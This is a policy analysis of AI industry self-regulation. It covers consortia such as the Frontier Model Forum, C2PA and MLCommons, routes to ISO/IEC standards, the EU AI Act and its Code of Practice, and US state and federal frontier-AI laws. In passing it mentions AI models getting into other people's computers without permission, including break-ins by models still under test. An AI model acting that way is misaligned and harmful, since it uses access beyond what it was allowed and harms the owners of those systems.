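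Rees concluded in 1994 that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care in one respect, because researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with chemical companies that stayed outside the programme, whereas almost all nuclear operators joined INPO at about the same time. Safety might have improved anyway because Three Mile Island frightened the operators, or because the NRC tightened its own rules. Peer inspection may well have helped, but nobody can say by how much, or whether it would have worked without the NRC.

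### Which conditions hold in AI

Andrew King, who co-wrote two of the studies of Responsible Care, has compared self-regulation programmes that work with those that don't. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he notes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have forums for agreeing on new rules. AI companies already have such forums, but how far they meet the other conditions depends on the structure of the industry and on what outsiders can measure.

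The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, even fewer than INPO had. This should help, because in a small group one company's behaviour noticeably affects the reputation of all, including its own. Suppose that in the earlier model there are six members, all complying, and the consortium catches only one shirker in ten. If one member shirks, the share that complies falls to five sixths and the benefit of membership falls from 40 to about 33. The shirker loses nearly 7 for certain and has a one-in-ten chance of losing the rest. Its expected loss is therefore 10, which is just enough to make it comply, whereas in a large group it would be only 4. This works only if outsiders notice that one of the six has shirked.

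Competition, however, encourages free-riding. King and Lenox point out that government regulation reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, so an operator that spent an extra month on repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to a rival. An AI developer that delays a model by a month might lose many. If the saving from shirking in the model rises from 10 to 25, a company will shirk even if all the others comply and the consortium catches half of all shirkers. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause. The small number of companies therefore makes it easier for them to watch one another, but a company that slows down could still lose customers to other members, or to xAI and the Chinese developers, which are outside the Forum.

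AI companies share a reputation to some extent. Jennifer Nash, writing about trade associations in general, observes that environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Many people see AI this way. Google and Nvidia signed the White House accord's promise on hacking even though the incidents that prompted it happened at other companies.

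AI companies may be easier to tell apart than chemical companies, however. In the 1980s, most people did not distinguish between chemical producers unless they lived near a plant. AI developers have famous products, and the Future of Life Institute grades each company separately. A customer who no longer trusts one chatbot can switch to another, so a company might even gain from a rival's accident. Yet famous brands don't always protect companies from a rival's mistakes. Barnett and King cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall.

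Even a strongly shared reputation may not lead to safer products, because an industry can also protect it through public relations. Chemical companies organised thousands of plant tours, and their association spent millions on advertising. After Responsible Care began, one member's accident did less damage to the others, although members were not cutting pollution any faster than non-members. AI companies could similarly reassure the public with well-written safety reports while changing little about how they train and release models.

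The analogy is weakest on measurement. Federal rules required chemical plants to report their emissions in pounds, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. Without those reports, nobody could have discovered that members were doing no better than non-members. Nuclear operators can count unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. AI has no comparable public record. Developers choose their own tests for dangerous abilities, and the results can be inconclusive, as Anthropic's quick biology tests were.

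Some aspects of AI safety are easier to count. A consortium could record each time a model got into someone else's computer without permission, or how long a company took to fix a reported jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's draft method for rating jailbreaks might also become a shared measure. But members could do well on these measures and still neglect a danger that has not yet caused an incident. Emissions were also an incomplete measure of chemical safety, since the results for pollution and accidents differed.

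AI companies face a threat of regulation, which Lenox considers the most obvious reason for an industry to regulate itself. The EU already has a law that covers general-purpose models, but no US agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. The NRC could shut down one badly run plant, whereas Congress would probably impose a new law on every developer, including those that had kept their promises.

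A regulator that steps in only when self-regulation fails also needs to know which company to act against. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could take its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Frontier Model Forum in its present form does not inspect its members, so it would have no findings to give an AI regulator, even if Congress created one with the power to stop a release.

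## How a consortium's document becomes a formal standard

A formal standard that specifies how to run a safety test and report the result could let outsiders compare AI developers as they compare chemical plants. AI companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write one, and they commonly share it through consortia, where they compare their practices, agree on a text and take it to a standards body. One consortium has done this for labels on AI-made images, though its text seems to have stalled at ISO. Another, which builds safety tests for chatbots, has had its benchmarks cited in two standards. Guidance on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models is further behind.

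### The route through ISO and IEC

Suppose several developers test their models for cyberattack skills in similar ways, and their consortium publishes an agreed method. By the ordinary route, the method would pass through five stages before it became an ISO/IEC standard:

1. Proposal: a national standards body, or a consortium with the right to do so, proposes a project to SC 42, the international AI committee. The members vote on whether to start, and several of them have to offer experts.
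2. Working draft: a group of experts writes the text. They may start from the consortium's version, but they can rewrite any of it.
3. Committee draft: the national bodies study the text and comment on it until the committee reaches consensus.
4. Draft international standard: the national bodies vote, usually over 12 weeks. According to ISO (2026), at least 75% of those casting a vote must approve. If 40 vote, 11 objections are enough to stop the draft.
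5. Final draft: the national bodies confirm the text in a second vote with the same threshold, and ISO and IEC publish it. The committee can skip this vote if the previous one led to no technical changes.

A consortium that the committee has accepted as a liaison organisation cannot vote, but it can send experts to the working groups. Those groups seek consensus rather than voting, so a consortium that brings a well-prepared text may have more influence than a country that brings no text.

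An existing text can also take one of two faster routes. Under the fast-track procedure, a national body or a liaison organisation of the highest category can submit an existing standard directly for the stage-four vote. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee above SC 42, has a separate route for publicly available specifications. A consortium first applies to become a recognised submitter, and the national bodies judge whether its procedures and patent rules are acceptable. If they approve, it can submit finished texts for a vote. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021.

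| Route | Where the text enters | Typical time | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project | Proposal | About three years | Anything |
| Fast track | National vote | About a year, if the vote goes well | Whatever it takes to satisfy objectors |
| Publicly available specification | National vote, once JTC 1 has recognised the consortium | About a year, if the vote goes well | The same, though the consortium can withdraw its text |
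| Citation in another standard | It doesn't enter; the consortium keeps it | Depends on the other standard | Nothing |

The JTC 1 route shares the name "publicly available specification", or PAS, with an interim ISO document that needs less agreement than a full standard. A document with PAS on its cover may therefore not have been through the vote at stage four.

### C2PA's text at ISO

The companies that signed the White House pledge in July 2023 promised to work with standards bodies on one subject, helping to develop a technical framework for telling AI-made images and sound from other material (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) had been working on such a framework since 2021. The Linux Foundation hosts the consortium, which has more than 500 members. Its specification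 describes Content Credentials, a signed record that travels with a file.

A news photographer's camera can create such a record when it takes a picture. If the picture editor crops the image in software that supports the specification, the software adds the crop to the record. If anyone later changes the picture without updating the record, the two will no longer match, and checking software will detect the mismatch. A screenshot of the picture does not include the record.

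C2PA published the first version of its specification in January 2022. In August 2024 it sent a draft of version 2.1 to the ISO committee for document formats for fast-track approval. A slide from C2PA (2024) listed the remaining steps: a working group would meet in Prague in November, C2PA would finish version 2.1, and the text would then be "off to publication". By January 2025, ISO had a draft, numbered 22144, ready for voting.

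ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* (2025) records that at least one reviewer objected to the draft. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists that reviewed it through a related committee, voted no that March. It had no objection to the technical details, but said the draft relied on outdated versions of other standards, including an old edition of Dublin Core, a widely used set of terms for describing documents. Only national bodies have a vote at ISO, so ASIS&T could not block the text by itself, but its complaint is typical of those raised in a formal review.

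By early December 2026 there was no sign that ISO had published the standard. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Authenticity of information* (2025), now lists it as a committee draft. DIN earlier listed it as a draft international standard, a later stage, so the text has probably gone back for more work, though DIN gives no reason. C2PA's guide for buyers, published in July 2026, doesn't mention an ISO standard, which C2PA would have good reason to advertise. The committee may still be pursuing the standard, since a related draft on PDF files, listed in ISS's *Authenticity of information* (2025), refers to Content Credentials "as formalized in ISO 22144".

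C2PA's specification has meanwhile reached version 2.4. If ISO publishes the text it received, the formal standard will already be several versions old. If the committee switches to the latest version instead, the national bodies will have new material to review. DIN Media's sales page, *Authenticity of Information* (2025), lists the 165-page draft of the formal standard for about €155, while C2PA's own specification is free online.

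JPEG Trust, an ordinary project on a similar subject, was finished sooner. ISO and IEC published this framework for recording where images and other media come from in January 2025. But iTeh's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), a catalogue entry, lists it as due for revision from the day after publication. The draft second edition, ISO's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), has an annex on how it relates to Content Credentials, which should help companies tell whether the two conflict.

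### C2PA's own conformance programme

In June 2025, without waiting for ISO, C2PA launched a conformance programme for products that create credentials, products that check them, and the authorities that issue the certificates used for signing. C2PA's specification defines how software must create and verify credentials but, as C2PA (2025) explains, not how companies put this into practice. Without the programme, two companies could both claim to follow the specification while each produced files that the other's software rejected.

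C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a public list of products that have passed assessment and a separate trust list for signing certificates. Software that checks a file can give two kinds of good result. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the file or its record since someone signed it. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the trust list. A forger who signs a fake photograph with a home-made certificate can get a "valid" result but not a "trusted" one, so a newspaper that accepted every "valid" picture would be easy to fool.

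By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Companies outside the programme can still declare that they follow the specification, and C2PA advises buyers to ask them for a demonstration.

C2PA calls a listing an "independent signal" that a product works. The listing is independent of the product's seller but not of the industry. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a page promoting its C2PA cameras, notes that Sony co-chairs C2PA's steering committee. This industry tie matters less than it would for a safety test, because the main test is whether one company's software can read another's files. Rivals and customers can try that themselves, and a product that failed would soon embarrass whoever had approved it.

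Neither C2PA nor ISO can make a large company adopt the C2PA specification. In September 2026 Apple published the design of a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the picture data at the sensor, develops the photograph in Apple's cloud and adds Apple's own signature to the result. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes this as moving trust away from C2PA. Making the specification an ISO standard would not have prevented this, since formal standards are usually voluntary too.

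### AILuminate and the standards that cite it

MLCommons, a benchmark consortium and liaison organisation to SC 42, has taken a less direct route. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous, illegal or otherwise harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to financial and medical advice. The software sends the chatbot a large set of prompts, and other AI models judge which replies break a set of written rules. MLCommons calls these rules the "AILuminate Benchmark Assessment Standard", but no standards body has approved them.

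MLCommons wants wider recognition for its AILuminate benchmark. It added French in February 2025, working with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), an announcement carried by insideHPC, called the release "the next step towards a global standard for AI safety". In late 2026 AILuminate was still a consortium's benchmark that SC 42 had not adopted. According to MLCommons, however, two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI systems, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. A company can follow either standard without running an MLCommons benchmark.

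MLCommons may gain more influence from two documents that SC 42 is still writing. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers what makes a good benchmark and how to assess the safety of generative AI. If its description of a good benchmark closely resembles AILuminate, rival benchmarks will have to adapt. ISO/IEC 42003 explains how to apply ISO/IEC 42001, and MLCommons wants it to recommend benchmarking throughout a system's life. MLCommons openly explains why it takes part by quoting the saying that "standards are made by those in the room". It invites people who don't want to deal with ISO's procedures to contribute through its own working groups. This brings in more people, but MLCommons decides which of their ideas to pass on.

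Benchmarks are also poorly suited to formal standards. Developers could train their models on any prompts printed in the standard, which would raise their scores without making the models safer. MLCommons keeps some of its prompts private for this reason, and it can replace them at any time, whereas a standards committee might need years. A more practical standard would set rules for building and running benchmarks and leave consortia to supply the prompts.

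AILuminate measures how a chatbot responds to hazardous requests. A model that refuses them all may still have dangerous skills that a jailbreak can unlock, so the benchmark would not settle the questions about frontier models in any case.

### Frontier safety is at an earlier stage

Governments and companies are still working out good practice for dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, set out its plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). It intends to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and is not seeking to impose requirements on them. An international network of government AI institutes has also produced a first best-practice document on evaluating models, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation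 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. Neither effort goes through ISO's procedures, so neither has produced a text that national standards bodies could vote on.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports are the obvious industry source for a formal standard. There is no public sign that NIST, CAISI or SC 42 has turned one of them into a document of its own. Government staff may have used the reports informally, but that would be hard to detect from outside. The most direct route to a formal standard appears to be the proposed US standard on managing frontier risks, which the Forum's director supports.

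Much of the delay is due to the state of the science. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* concedes that the science of measuring AI safety is still relatively immature. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* offers "a snapshot of current practices", which can help a company plan its next round of tests but is not meant to stay fixed for years. Existing standards offer limited help. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and were designed for narrower systems, and the safety practices that frontier developers have since adopted often don't fit established risk management.

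AI risks can also change while a standard is being written. The AI Security Institute warns that they now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. A committee that had started three years ago on a standard for tests before public release might now be publishing one that doesn't cover break-ins by models still under test, such as the ones companies disclosed in 2026.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

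ISO/IEC 42001 is the formal standard that comes closest to covering how an AI developer runs its business. It requires a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its work with AI. The organisation has to:

- adopt an AI policy with the support of its leadership, and decide who is responsible for what
- assess the risks of its AI work and choose how to deal with them
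- assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society
- keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what has gone wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and how staff can report concerns. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision.

If a developer finds that its new model can help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess the risk against its own criteria, choose safeguards, and have the responsible managers accept any remaining risk. If they accept a high risk, the company can release the model and still conform. A certifier could object that the company had skipped the assessment or ignored its own criteria, but not that the model was too dangerous, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

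Leaving out such a limit makes sense because the standard is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including a bank with a credit-scoring tool, and a limit on virology skills would be irrelevant to most of them. It would also require a test and a pass mark that frontier developers haven't agreed on. Still, the outcome is close to the Seoul pledge, under which each company sets its own threshold.

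*Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, describes how large technology companies pressed the European standards committee, JTC 21, to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard under the EU's AI Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, explained that the ISO standard covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act covers products. The European Commission added that ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert on both the ISO and European committees feared that ISO's definition would let companies weigh people's rights against their own profits.

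The committee eventually agreed to review the text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but the companies did not get the standard adopted unchanged.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Some national bodies publish lists of their AI committees, and the Observatory counted those too.

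| Committee | People counted | Business | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (Europe) | 143 | 38% companies, 17% consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| AFNOR (France) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI (UK) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Dutch committee | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer than the branches of Philips |

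The figures for JTC 21 are the least reliable. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU at more than 300, so the sample may cover less than half of them. Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their membership online, which may inflate their share, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee. The headline figure of 55% also combines companies with consultancies, whose clients are unknown. The national figures come from official lists and show the same majority, so the overall finding is probably right.

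Headcounts may even understate the advantage of large companies. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so reach the European committee through several delegations. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Hallensleben's counterparts in those delegations must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they also help shape it.

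Everyone else has to spend a lot of money and time to take part. Members of national bodies pay fees, experts usually cover their own travel and hotels, and the trade union representative described the work as a full-time job. One non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

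The Commission replied that a majority from industry is "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical", and that more civil society experts take part than for other safety laws. Writing a useful test for frontier models does require people who have run such tests, but that need doesn't justify any particular mix of companies. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current and six former IBM employees on JTC 21, and did not mention Anthropic or OpenAI. Technical expertise also can't settle how much risk to the public is acceptable, and the people who would bear that risk have the fewest seats.

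The Commission's defence of the committee's openness is weaker. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that transparency is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, but the same code forbids participants to reveal who else was in a meeting. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to explain itself after a complaint from CEO.

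Near the end of the process, anyone in a member country can comment on a draft European standard during the public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body, according to ETUC's newsletter for trade unionists, the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter also reports that JTC 21 has set strict time limits on dealing with comments. The limits will speed up the work, but they will probably be hardest on groups with only one person to cover everything.

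Better disclosure would be comparatively easy. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter by environmental and human rights groups, asks standards bodies to separate the companies that a standard will govern from other participants, publish registers of interests, and explain what they did with each contribution. The groups had climate standards in mind, but requiring consultants to name their clients would address one of the main complaints about JTC 21.

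### Speed or legitimacy

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a trade-off for governments that is much the same for consortia. It rates a small group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives a worldwide process the opposite ratings. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but C2PA's experience fits them, since it has released several versions of its specification while ISO has been considering one.

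The paper recommends that the small group set safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect the values of those who choose them. This conclusion is doubtful because people outside the group may suffer if a threshold is too lax, so legitimacy matters most here. A consortium working alone is better suited to choosing a file format, because its own members suffer much of the harm from a bad one.

Formal committees are less representative than their rules suggest, and business representatives hold the majority on committees that publish their membership. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that their procedure can still stop large companies from getting their way. Only member companies sit on the Frontier Model Forum's board, so nobody there would have been in a position to object.

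A consortium and a formal committee could divide the work on frontier AI safety. The consortium could keep the test tasks up to date, much as C2PA updates its trust list without rewriting its specification. The committee could decide which dangers every developer must test for, what developers must publish, and who may set the pass mark. The committee's work would take years, and companies would go on setting their own pass marks in the meantime.

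## How law gives force to industry standards

Most standards are voluntary, but a law can attach consequences to following or ignoring them. The EU's AI Act gives legal protection to companies that follow certain European standards, and some advantages to those that sign an official code. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they use standards, and to follow what they publish. Two bills in the US Congress would rely on private organisations to verify what developers do. In each case, people outside the legislature supply much of the detail, and many of them work for the companies concerned.

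### Presumption of compliance under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets strict but broad rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 17, for example, requires the company behind such a system to have a quality management system covering how it designs, tests and corrects its products. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU product laws have done since 1985.

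A standard acquires its legal effect in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it.
2. JTC 21, the European AI committee, drafts the text.
3. The Commission checks the substance against the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a harmonised standard, it has to work out what Article 17 requires and persuade an inspector that it got this right. If it follows a cited standard, the law presumes that it complies, and the inspector has to show otherwise. The company may still choose another method, and the authorities can act against a product that follows the standard but breaks the law.

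The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses. The first standard the Commission has cited under the Act, EN 18286, addresses quality management, so the recruitment company can't rely on it for its duties on training data or accuracy. For recruitment and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, companies may assess their own conformity, so a company could claim the presumption without hiring an outside auditor.

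EN 18286 had input from outside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard-setting, contributed from the beginning. The standards bodies approved the text in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard took legal effect on 14 October.

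### Late standards and a postponed law

The other standards are late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs the AIQI Consortium, partly attributes the delay to the scale of the work. Hundreds of experts were also arguing over working methods, participation rules and governance. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 added to the delay.

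In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure. A draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 deals with any comments in the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". It still disadvantages small groups, because a consumer organisation that finds a weakness during the enquiry may have to wait for a second edition to see it fixed, while companies already use the first.

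The EU also postponed part of the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, explains that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards were delayed and member states were slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
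| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The committee, on which business appears to hold the majority, ran late, and companies gained up to 16 more months before the rules bind them. There is no evidence that companies stalled the committee to get this result. The new dates are also tight. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 35 JTC 21 documents still under development, including the main standard on risk management.

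None of these standards was written for frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and for now it directs developers of those models to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The Code of Practice explains how they can do so. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting from September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, and nearly 1,000 participants, including people from companies, universities and civil society, could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The final version appeared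 in July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. More than two dozen companies had signed all of it by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the Commission's list of signatories.

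The safety chapter is more specific than any of the pledges. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The company must also give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

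The White House accord of September 2026 calls for a similar set of internal controls, but each signatory decides for itself what the terms mean. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 interprets the text using ordinary legal methods, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist. Given this guidance, a company that gave one junior employee all four responsibilities could not easily claim to have understood the Code.

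Companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires them to set criteria and justify them, much as the Seoul pledge did, but the AI Office receives the framework and can challenge the justification. The public may see less, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. Mistral, which signed the Seoul pledge but had published no framework by June 2026, could therefore meet the Code without publishing its full framework.

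### What signing changes

The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament briefing points out that only harmonised standards give a company the presumption of compliance. A signatory can still use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission focuses on whether the company follows the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

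The AI Office promised to be lenient for the first year with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

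The fines are for breaking the Act, so Meta, which refused to sign the Code, faces the same maximum as Google, which signed it. Ignoring the Code is not a separate offence, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest way of showing that it obeys the law. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

A fine this large could deter a company even if it is unlikely to be caught. In the earlier example, a company saved $10 million by skipping a safety test. If a company has a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, so even a 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €30 million. This assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which it probably wouldn't for a single missed test.

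### California's duty to explain

California passed the first US law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

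Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as examples of recognised standards. "Industry-consensus best practices" is a looser category, and the law does not specify who decides when an industry has reached consensus. The Frontier Model Forum's reports, which the Forum already presents as best practice, are the obvious candidates for this category.

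California law can give force to an industry document that neither the state's legislature nor a standards body has approved. Suppose the Forum finishes its method for rating jailbreaks, and a developer commits in its framework to rate every reported jailbreak by this method and fix the most dangerous ones within 30 days. The Forum can't penalise the developer for breaking that promise, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bars the developer from making materially false statements about its compliance.

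The developer could also have written that it had considered the Forum's method and preferred its own. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer can weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with an explanation within 30 days. It may also black out parts of the text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A careful company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that makes vague ones.

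The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer that saved $10 million by skipping a test would still be $9 million ahead after paying a $1 million penalty, even if the state were certain to catch it. Repeated violations, bad publicity or lawsuits might reduce or erase that gain.

Supporters value the law mainly for the information it produces. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Lawfare notes that the law formalises practices that a few developers, such as Anthropic, had already adopted. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which none of the voluntary pledges required.

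### Carnegie's assessment and New York's law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, examines SB 53 after a year. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows government bodies to check their claims. The report defends this approach as an answer to what it calls an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first.

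According to the Carnegie report, the law's effect will depend on choices California is still making, including which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for industry standards. If the state accepts a sentence such as "we take account of relevant standards", the duty to explain will change little. If it expects developers to name each standard and explain where they depart from it, outsiders will be able to compare companies.

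The report also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This reservation is significant because SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and verification is half of the approach named in the report's title. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI, though according to the report they did the work before moving.

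The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed went further than California's SB 53. It required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, preferred this version in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

The law also gives industry standards force when it requires companies to act reasonably, because a court can treat the standards as evidence of what a careful company does. But a court can also decide that the whole industry is careless. In 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. Under such a rule, a developer could not defend an unsafe release merely by showing that it had followed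 a consortium's guidance.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The resulting amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The two laws now compare as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same |
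| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Oversight | Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general |

Illinois has passed a law of the same type. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach in all three states, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a good reason not to write a particular cyber test into a statute, but a weaker reason to drop a duty to be reasonable, since what counts as reasonable can change with the technology.

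### Private verifiers in the bills before Congress

A law can also rely on private organisations to check developers. A regulator would approve these organisations and act on what they found. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

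*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for a federal law that were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on who does the checking and how much the government decides in advance.

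| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Approval before an advanced model's release | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
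| Status in early December 2026 | Bill, not passed | Revised bill, not passed | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act would probably give industry standards the most influence. A verification organisation has to check a developer against some standard, and if the government doesn't set a binding one, the organisation may use the developer's own framework or a consortium's guidance. Under the MONITOR Act, private organisations would also verify developers, but a developer would need approval before each release.

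The SAFE AI Act would leave industry the least room to regulate itself. Evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. The government would need evaluators who understand frontier models as well as the developers do, but companies can pay such people far more than it can. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

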